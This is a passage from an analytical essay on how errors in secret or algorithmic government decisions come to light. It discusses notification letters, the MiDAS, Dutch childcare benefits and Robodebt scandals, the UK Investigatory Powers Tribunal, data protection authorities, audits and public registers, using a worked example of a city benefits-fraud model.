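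The job seekers did not value the appeal more in a system that made more mistakes, as they should have if they saw it only as a way to correct mistakes. One explanation is that people feel respected when somebody will listen to them, even if they don't expect to need it. For the city, this means that a survey in which claimants praise the appeals board is weak evidence of how many will write to it. *Algorithmic Inequality, Contestability, and Policy Support*, a registered trial with about 12,000 Italians, comes closer to real behaviour because its design requires participants to give up lottery tickets to appeal an algorithm's decision on a benefit voucher.

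AI probably has a real but modest effect on people's willingness to contest. If mentioning a model reduced the city's contest rate from 5% to 4%, the chance of exposing the shared error would fall only from 87% to 80%. The city could also counteract the effect by stating in the letter that the model relies on files that may be out of date.

### Three scandals in which people got letters

Australia, Michigan and the Netherlands all used software to pursue people for benefits they supposedly had to repay. All three sent notices, but oversight failed at a different stage each time.

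In Michigan, people did not see the notice. In October 2013, the state's unemployment agency introduced MiDAS, a system that looked for discrepancies between claimants' records and information from employers. When it found one, it sent the claimant a questionnaire, often through their online account with the agency. Many of these people had stopped claiming benefits months or years before and had no reason to log in. If they did not answer within ten days, the system could treat their silence as evidence of fraud, demand the money back and add a penalty of four times the amount.

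Some first heard of the accusation when the state took their tax refund or part of their wages, after the 30-day appeal period had ended. The agency later reviewed 22,427 fraud findings that MiDAS had made without any human involvement and reversed 93% of them. The formula should use the share of people who actually learned of the accusation, not the share the agency recorded as notified, which may have been close to 100%. A city that sends its letters to an online account should therefore count how many claimants open them, and mail paper copies to the rest.

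Parents in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal knew that the tax administration wanted money from them, and many objected, but their cases failed in court. For years the administration reclaimed a family's entire childcare benefit, often tens of thousands of euros, over a small error such as an unpaid part of the parents' own contribution. The Council of State, the highest court for such cases, upheld this practice until October 2019. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee concluded in its report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), that the administrative courts had helped keep the practice going. The government resigned the following month.

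The illustration assumed that each complaint has an independent 50% chance of success. In the Dutch cases, one legal question decided many complaints at once, so hundreds of parents could object without improving the odds. If a court is equally likely to accept the argument of the city's claimants in every case or to reject it in every case, the probability of exposing the error drops from 87% to 49%, and sending more letters would barely raise it.

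The Dutch case also involved a covert decision. From 2013 the administration used a risk model to select applications for closer checks, and for some years the model's inputs included whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The letters demanding repayment did not mention this. Parents could dispute the missing contribution, but they could not know that their nationality might have led to the checks.

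Under the Australian scheme known as Robodebt, people received notices, contested them and won, but the scheme continued. From 2015 the government looked for overpaid benefits by taking people's yearly income from tax records and spreading it evenly over 26 fortnights. Someone who was out of work for 13 fortnights and then earned A$2,000 in each of the other 13 (A$26,000 in total) was treated as earning A$1,000 in every fortnight, and so appeared to have concealed income while on benefits. The government issued debts to people who could not disprove the figure with old payslips.

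In March 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard benefit appeals, ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt. Carney decided other cases the same way. The department did not appeal these rulings. This benefited the department, because an appeal would have gone to a higher level of the tribunal that published its decisions. First-level decisions were unpublished and bound the department only in the individual case.

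Robodebt continued for more than two and a half years after Carney's first ruling, until the government conceded a test case in the Federal Court in November 2019. The court approved a settlement in 2021 and put the unlawful claims at A$1.76 billion or more, against about 433,000 people. Claimants had exposed the shared error in writing and with reasons, but the department corrected it only for those who had complained, a failure that the 87% leaves out.

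### Deterrence

If the prospect of a letter deters officials from misusing a system, counting corrected files understates the value of notification. The Constitutional Court of South Africa expected this effect when it required notice after wiretaps. Suppose an employee of the benefits office secretly investigates ten personal enemies. If each has a 16% chance of receiving a letter, there is an 83% chance that at least one finds out. The employee cannot know which one, and a single complaint might end their career.

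This argument is good when officials know they are doing something wrong. The South African police officers who lied to a judge to tap two journalists' phones might have hesitated if the law had required that the journalists be notified. The argument is much weaker for honest mistakes. Nobody at the city decided that the housing file should list former tenants, so a notification requirement would not have deterred anyone.

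Michigan and Australia also sent very large numbers of notices without becoming more careful. Complaints deter misuse only if they have consequences for the people who could change the system, and when the Australian department lost a case before the tribunal, it had to cancel just one debt. Deterrence is also hard to measure, because misuse that never happened leaves no record. It may even backfire if officials who fear complaints ask to postpone more notices.

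A duty to notify could still make the city more careful by creating work for its officials. If 500 claimants may each return a form that an official must answer within a month, a manager has a reason to correct errors in the housing file before the model runs. But this depends on many people returning the form, so the contest rate still matters.

### Raising the rates

Since the three shares multiply, doubling any of them doubles the number of corrections, but the contest rate has by far the most room to grow. If every objection succeeded, the city would correct 4 errors instead of 2. If it notified all 500 claimants, it would correct 12 or 13. If half of the 80 notified claimants contested instead of one in twenty, it would correct 20.

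A rise in appeals does not necessarily mean that the added cases are weaker. In Medicare Advantage, the share of refusals that people appealed rose from 7.5% in 2019 to 11.5% in 2024, while insurers continued to reverse more than 80% of the refusals appealed. In New York, the number of appeals against insurers also grew, and the share that succeeded rose from 38% in 2019 to almost 53% in 2025, according to a study of about 51,000 cases reported by Healthcare Dive, a trade publication. There is no sign yet that strong cases are running out, but this does not prove that the next person to appeal would win, because insurers may have become less careful over the same period.

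Legal aid has traditionally helped people who have a case but don't know how to make it, and software is now a cheaper alternative. PBS's *How patients are using AI to fight back against denied insurance claims* describes companies whose AI tools write detailed appeal letters for patients in a fraction of the time a person would need. Claimants hardly need such a letter to correct a wrong housing entry, but they need much more help than a form can offer if their file is correct and they suspect that the model gives too much weight to age.

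Making it easier to complain also brings more unfounded complaints. The Digital Services Act allows platforms to suspend users who repeatedly file obviously baseless complaints, and Maynard counts 1.65 million such suspensions in half a year, nearly all at YouTube. A benefits office should be slow to copy this, because it deals with far fewer people and one unfair suspension could silence the claimant whose objection would have exposed the housing file.

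The city could also review cases without waiting for an objection. If it did so for the 80 notified claimants and half of the reviews succeeded, it would correct 40 errors. Michigan's later review shows how much an agency can find by rechecking decisions that most people never contested. But since the housing file would only confirm the flag, the reviewer has to ask the claimant, and telephone or visit if the claimant doesn't reply.

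All of these measures increase the number of people who win, but a rule about what happens after a win could correct more errors. The Royal Commission that investigated Robodebt recommended in 2023 that the tribunal's successor publish decisions with wider significance and that the department set up a system for identifying such decisions. The city could go further and require whoever upholds an objection to find every other flag that relied on the same faulty source. At the original rates of 16%, 5% and 50%, and if people's chances of winning are independent, the city would then correct about 433 of the 500 errors on average instead of 2, without sending any more letters.

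## Checks that do not depend on notification

Even in countries that require notification letters, many people never get one, and most recipients may not reply. Mistakes in secret decisions can also come to light when people who merely suspect something complain to a tribunal or ask a data protection authority to check their file, or when inspectors examine a system without waiting for a complaint.

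### The Investigatory Powers Tribunal

The British tribunal that satisfied the Strasbourg court in *Kennedy* and *Big Brother Watch* hears complaints about covert surveillance by intelligence services, police forces, councils and other public bodies. Berry (2023), in *Investigatory Powers Tribunal Claims and Complaints*, a guide for lawyers who represent the police, counts twelve members, all judges or senior lawyers. In one case, the Tribunal ruled that Poole council should not have used covert surveillance to check whether a family lived in a school's catchment area. The Tribunal probably could not hear a complaint about the city's fraud score, because comparing files is not one of the covert techniques it supervises. However, a city could set up a body that works the same way.

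People who complain to the Tribunal do not need evidence. Singh (2025) explained in *The Investigatory Powers Tribunal*, a lecture looking back on seven years as its president, that they often need only describe what happened to the best of their knowledge or belief. Public authorities must then give the Tribunal any documents and information it requires. The Tribunal can also ask the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, who supervises the use of surveillance powers, to inspect an authority, without warning if necessary. When one police force maintained that it held nothing relevant, inspectors went to its offices, interviewed staff and reviewed its records.

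The complainant sees much less. If evidence has to stay secret, the Tribunal can appoint a lawyer who questions witnesses in the closed hearing and argues for the disclosure of particular documents. This lawyer assists the judges and, unlike ZZ's special advocates, does not represent the complainant. If the complainant wins, the Tribunal can quash authorisations, award compensation and order the destruction of data. It cannot award legal costs, even against an authority that keeps breaching its orders.

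If the Investigatory Powers Tribunal investigates and finds nothing unlawful, it tells the complainant that it has made "no determination" in their favour. According to its *Possible complaint outcomes*, this can mean either that there was no surveillance or that the surveillance was lawful. Computer Weekly's *The Investigatory Powers Tribunal explained* traces this ambiguity to an earlier tribunal, created in 1985, which never upheld a complaint. The ambiguity was meant to stop criminals and foreign agents from complaining just to find out whether anyone was watching them.

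For the 500 claimants with a wrong housing entry, such a reply would be nearly useless. A tribunal that asks whether the city acted lawfully could read the whole file, see a second adult listed and conclude that the investigator had good reason to check. The claimant would get "no determination", and the wrong entry would remain uncorrected.

The Tribunal is more useful on questions of law, which it can settle in public without revealing the facts. It assumes the complainant's allegations are true, rules on whether such conduct would be lawful, and then investigates in private what happened. A similar body could decide in public whether a fraud model may use a claimant's age, without making the city reveal whether its model does.

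### Who complains, and how many win

The Tribunal received fewer than 100 complaints in 2001, about 250 in 2015 and more than 400 in 2023. In 2024 it received over 800, but more than 400 of these concerned the Manchester Arena bombing. Singh expected about 450 in 2025. Roughly a third of complaints are against the police and other law enforcement agencies, a third against the intelligence services and a third against local and other public authorities.

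These numbers are small. IPCO's *Publication of Investigatory Powers Commissioner’s 2023 Annual Report* (2025) reports just under 360,000 authorisations to use investigatory powers in 2023, or about 900 for every complaint. Authorisations and complaints do not correspond one to one, since several authorisations can concern one target and many complainants were never under surveillance.

The campaign group Police Spies Out of Lives quotes a report in which the Tribunal said that less than 4% of complainants won in each year from 2017 to 2021. The Tribunal inferred that in the other 96% of cases there had been either no surveillance or lawful surveillance. That inference goes too far, because the Tribunal dismisses the vast majority of complaints as "frivolous or vexatious", a category it has no duty to consider. In 2021 it decided 372 cases and found for no complainant, but only 13% of those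 cases ended in "no determination".

Many of the dismissed complaints are probably baseless, because people can easily think the state is watching them when it is not. But the success rate would also be low if the people with the best cases did not know they had a case.

### What one complaint uncovered

In August 2018, police in Northern Ireland searched the homes of Barry McCaffrey and Trevor Birney, two journalists whose film about a mass murder included leaked documents. They suspected that the police had also secretly tried to identify their sources, and complained to the Tribunal in June 2019. Its investigation uncovered police requests for McCaffrey's phone records in 2012 and 2013. He had not known about the 2013 request, which was almost six years old when he complained. The police objected that his complaint was too late, but eventually dropped the objection.

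In December 2024 the Investigatory Powers Tribunal quashed both authorisations and another for surveillance in 2018, for which it awarded each journalist £4,000. These details come from the Tribunal's press summary and judgment in *McCaffrey and Birney v PSNI and others*.

Documents disclosed in another claim before the Tribunal revealed that authorities had also obtained the phone records of Vincent Kearney, then a BBC correspondent. He and the BBC filed claims in May 2024. The Investigatory Powers Tribunal's *BBC & Kearney and Moore v PSNI and Others* (2026) states that MI5, the domestic intelligence service, first requested his data in 2006. In July 2026 the Tribunal ordered MI5 and the Northern Irish police to each pay him £10,000. 36 Group's *Tribunal rules MI5 and PSNI unlawfully accessed Journalist’s Communications Data* (2026), written by a barrister who assisted the Tribunal, reports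 that this is thought to be the first time Britain's security services have had to pay damages to a journalist. The Tribunal heard a claim by another journalist, Christopher Moore, at the same time. The authorities disclosed nothing openly in his case, and he received only "no determination".

Kearney also benefited from the rules of proof. Once a claimant has shown that an authority interfered with their rights, the authority must prove that the interference was justified. The Tribunal refused MI5's late request for time to produce more evidence, partly because it thought MI5 very unlikely to be able to justify decisions it had made nearly 20 years earlier. In German damages cases, the claimant has to prove that the surveillance was unlawful, at least if the G10 Commission approved it. The British rule is fairer to people who learn of a measure late, since an authority that keeps the measure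 secret for decades bears the risk of losing its own evidence.

But all this began with a search that two people were bound to notice. If the police had only requested phone records, probably nobody would have complained. Publicity may then have encouraged others to complain. The Irish News (2024) reported 9 Tribunal cases naming the Northern Irish police in 2022, 16 in 2023 and 33 in the first part of 2024.

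### Indirect access through a data protection authority

Under Article 17 of the Law Enforcement Directive, people who cannot see what the police hold on them can also ask the data protection authority to examine the file on their behalf. States must give the authority effective powers, such as ordering the police to correct or delete data. In its reply, the authority has to tell the person only that it has made all the necessary checks and that they can go to court.

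A Belgian known as BA received a reply of this kind. The country's security authority had refused him a clearance because he had taken part in demonstrations. The law firm DeBandt recounts that in 2020 he asked the body that supervises police information who was processing his data, and requested access to all of it. The body answered that it had made the necessary checks. As Gobert emphasises in a case note, he could not make the request any other way, because Belgian law requires people to send such requests to this body rather than to the police. When he sued, the first court held that it had no jurisdiction.

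BA appealed together with an association, the Ligue des droits humains, and the Brussels court of appeal referred the case to the Court of Justice of the European Union. The Court of Justice ruled on 16 November 2023 (EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, *CJEU Case C-333/22 / Judgment*, 2023). Schröder notes in *Effective judicial remedy against the competent supervisory authority* that this was the second important data protection judgment in just over a year to bear the association's name. The first concerned airline passengers' data.

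The CJEU held that people must be able to challenge the authority's decision to close its check. It upheld the rule on short replies but treated it as a minimum, so the authority should say more unless secrecy prevents it. Even then, the court hearing the challenge must be able to examine the reasons and evidence behind the authority's conclusion.

After this ruling, both the authority and a judge may look at the file, but neither knows who lives with the claimant. An official who opened the file of one of the 500 would see that a city department had listed a second adult, and would have little reason to doubt it. The authority could get around this by asking every applicant the same few questions, including who lives at their address. Because everyone would be asked, applicants could not infer from the questions what is in their files.

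The city's claimants would normally have direct access under the GDPR, so they would need Article 17 mainly if the investigators acted as a criminal investigation authority. Either way, they would have to suspect something before making a request.

### Sampling flags and reading logs

An inspector can start without a complaint. Suppose one picks flags at random from the city's 2,000 and, once the investigations are over, asks each claimant whether the data are right. A quarter of the flags rest on outdated housing entries, so the chance that a sample of *n* flags includes at least one of them is approximately

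1 − 0.75^*n*

With seven flags, the chance is 87%, the same as for the 80 letters in the earlier illustration. With 20 flags, it is over 99%.

The inspector has to ask the claimants, though, because the flags will agree with the housing file however large the sample. Sampling therefore involves some notification, but on a small scale and at a time the inspector chooses. It also often misses rare errors. If an error affected only five of the 2,000 flags, a sample of 50 would include at least one of them about 12% of the time.

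The city could also learn a lot from its own investigators, who left the payments unchanged in 450 of the mistaken cases, typically after finding no second adult. If they recorded the reason each time, anyone who sorted the closed files by reason would soon notice the housing file.

Logs help to uncover deliberate abuse. Article 25 of the Law Enforcement Directive requires police systems to record when somebody consults data, the justification and, as far as possible, who it was. A benefits office could keep similar logs. The city investigates only claimants whom the model has flagged, so in the case of the employee who secretly investigates ten personal enemies, an inspector would find all ten by comparing the files opened with the list of flags. The inspector would miss any whom the model had flagged anyway or for whom the employee could invent a flag. With letters at the German rate, there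 was an 83% chance that at least one of the ten would find out.

Inspections can also lead to letters to the people affected, but only in serious cases. The British Commissioner must inform people of a serious error that affected them if doing so is in the public interest. An error counts as serious only if it caused significant prejudice or harm, and a breach of human rights is not enough by itself. A claimant who was investigated but lost no benefits would probably not qualify.

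### Auditing for group discrimination

In the earlier example, the model flagged 5% of claimants in one district and 1.25% elsewhere. An auditor with access to all the flags would see this difference at once, but it alone does not prove discrimination, because fraud might be more common in that district.

The auditor should next compare how often flags prove right in each area. The district and the rest of the city each have 1,000 flags, and 300 of the 2,000 flagged claimants are committing fraud. If investigators found 150 of those 300 in the district and 150 elsewhere, flags would be equally reliable in both areas. If they found 50 in the district and 250 elsewhere, a flag would be right 5% of the time in the district and 25% of the time elsewhere, so investigators would be pursuing people in the district on much weaker evidence. This comparison can mislead if investigators search harder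 in one area, so the auditor should also have them investigate some randomly chosen claimants in both areas, using the same method.

A Dutch case shows why the auditor needs data on characteristics that the model does not use. The agency that pays student grants used a risk profile to choose students for home visits that checked whether they had moved out of their parents' homes. The profile was based on their type of education, their age and how far they lived from their parents. It did not include ethnic origin, but in 2024 the government apologised after an outside investigation found that the checks had indirectly discriminated against students with a migration background. A student could not have discovered this alone, even from a letter that accurately described the three factors.

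### The German ruling on police software

An audit finds problems in a system that is already running, but a court can limit when the police may use a system at all. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court did so on 16 February 2023, when it ruled on laws in Hesse and Hamburg that allowed software to link separate police databases and search them for connections between people, places and events. The police in Hesse were using a platform based on software from the American company Palantir thousands of times a year. The Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, a civil rights organisation, had coordinated the complaints that led to the ruling.

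The court held that such an analysis interferes with people's rights separately from the original collection of the data, because the police can learn new things about them. Someone who entered the files as a witness or a victim can turn up in a search for suspects. How serious the interference is depends on which data the police include and what the software can do with them, and a more serious interference needs a stronger justification. Both laws allowed analysis to prevent certain crimes without requiring a sufficiently specific danger. The court declared Hamburg's rule void and gave Hesse until the end of September 2023 to replace its own. The court was particularly cautious about self-learning systems, whose results officials may be unable to trace.

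Hesse changed its law in 2023, Bavaria adopted rules for such software in 2024, and Baden-Württemberg followed in November 2025. The Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte has taken several of the states' laws to the Constitutional Court. The federal government's plans for automated analysis by the intelligence services raise similar questions.

A threshold of this kind protects people who will never hear about a search, because the police must have a good enough reason to run it. It does not help someone whose record is wrong if the police have such a reason.

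### Registers and access records

Public registers list the systems an authority uses. Amsterdam and Helsinki opened registers of their algorithms in 2020, and the Netherlands has had a national one since 2022. The AI Act creates an EU-wide database of high-risk systems. From December 2027, public authorities must also register their use of Annex III systems there.

If the city's fraud model counts as high-risk, it belongs in the public part of this database. Systems for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control go into a non-public part that only the European Commission and certain national authorities can read. Outsiders will therefore learn least about these systems, whose results people are also least likely to hear about. A journalist or an association could use a public entry to start an investigation, but claimants could not learn from it whether the model had flagged them.

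Estonia's Data Tracker, on the state's online portal, shows people which authorities have looked at their data, when and why. Not every database takes part, and authorities can withhold entries that would endanger an investigation. People can use the tracker to spot deliberate snooping, for example if an office they have never dealt with has opened their file.

In the city, the model's monthly run would leave the same entry for all 100,000 claimants. An investigator's search for one household would stand out, so the city would have to hide that entry until the investigation was over. After that, the tracker would work much like a letter that claimants have to fetch themselves, and people who never log in would miss it, as many did in Michigan.

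### Actions by associations

Associations can go to court before anyone knows a system has affected them, as the organisations that challenged SyRI did. Under Article 80 of the GDPR, they can represent people who instruct them, and member states may also let them act without instructions. In a German consumer federation's case against Meta, the CJEU ruled in 2022 that an association acting without instructions does not have to identify a particular person whose data the company misused.

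The Law Enforcement Directive guarantees less. Its Article 55 covers only associations that an affected person has instructed, and people must already suspect something before they would instruct one. Member states can go further than the directive requires.

The UN human rights office pointed out in a 2014 report on digital privacy that access to a remedy depends on both notice and standing, the right to bring a case. On this reasoning, courts should be generous about standing where notice is impossible. The usual objection, a fair one, is that they would then have to judge laws in the abstract, without the facts of a real case. But this objection is weaker when it comes from a state that keeps those facts secret.

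Associations still depend on what the authority discloses. Liberty and Privacy International brought a claim over MI5's handling of personal data, and the Investigatory Powers Tribunal (2023) declared that MI5 and the Home Secretary had acted unlawfully. Privacy International's *Landmark ruling exposes years of rule breaking by MI5* quotes the Tribunal's finding that MI5 "had not been forthcoming" about the seriousness of the problems. During an earlier case brought by Privacy International, MI5 had also failed to tell the Tribunal about its unlawful handling of data. A power to demand secret files is much less useful if the agency does not mention the ones that matter, so unannounced inspections are very important.

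### Which check finds which mistake

The table compares the four main checks, assuming that the people who carry them out are competent and independent.

| Error | Notice | Open remedy | Indirect access | Audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong fact about one person | Good, if the letter states the fact | Poor, unless the person guesses which fact is wrong | Poor, unless the authority asks the person | Poor, unless the file is in the sample |
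| Data error shared by many | Good, if a few people reply and the city traces the cause | Poor, because few of those affected complain | Poor, because each request concerns one file | Good, if the inspector asks claimants |
| Bias against a group | Poor | Possible, if the tribunal examines the whole model | Poor | Good, if the auditor has data on the groups |
| Deliberate abuse | Fair, if the abuser cannot stop the letter | Good, once somebody suspects it | Fair, if the authority reads the logs | Good, if the logs are complete |
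| Does it need an informed person? | Yes, to reply | Yes, to complain | Yes, to make the request | Only to check personal facts |

An audit depends least on informed complainants and would be the cheapest place for the city to start. Interviewing 20 flagged claimants would almost certainly expose the fault in the housing file, and the city already has the electronic records needed to compare districts. But an audit would probably miss the error in the file of the claimant whose paid carer was counted as a partner. That claimant's housing entry is correct, no other file contains the same mistake, and an inspector sampling 20 files has a 1% chance of including this one. The claimant could explain the mistake in one sentence, but only after learning how the city had classified the carer.
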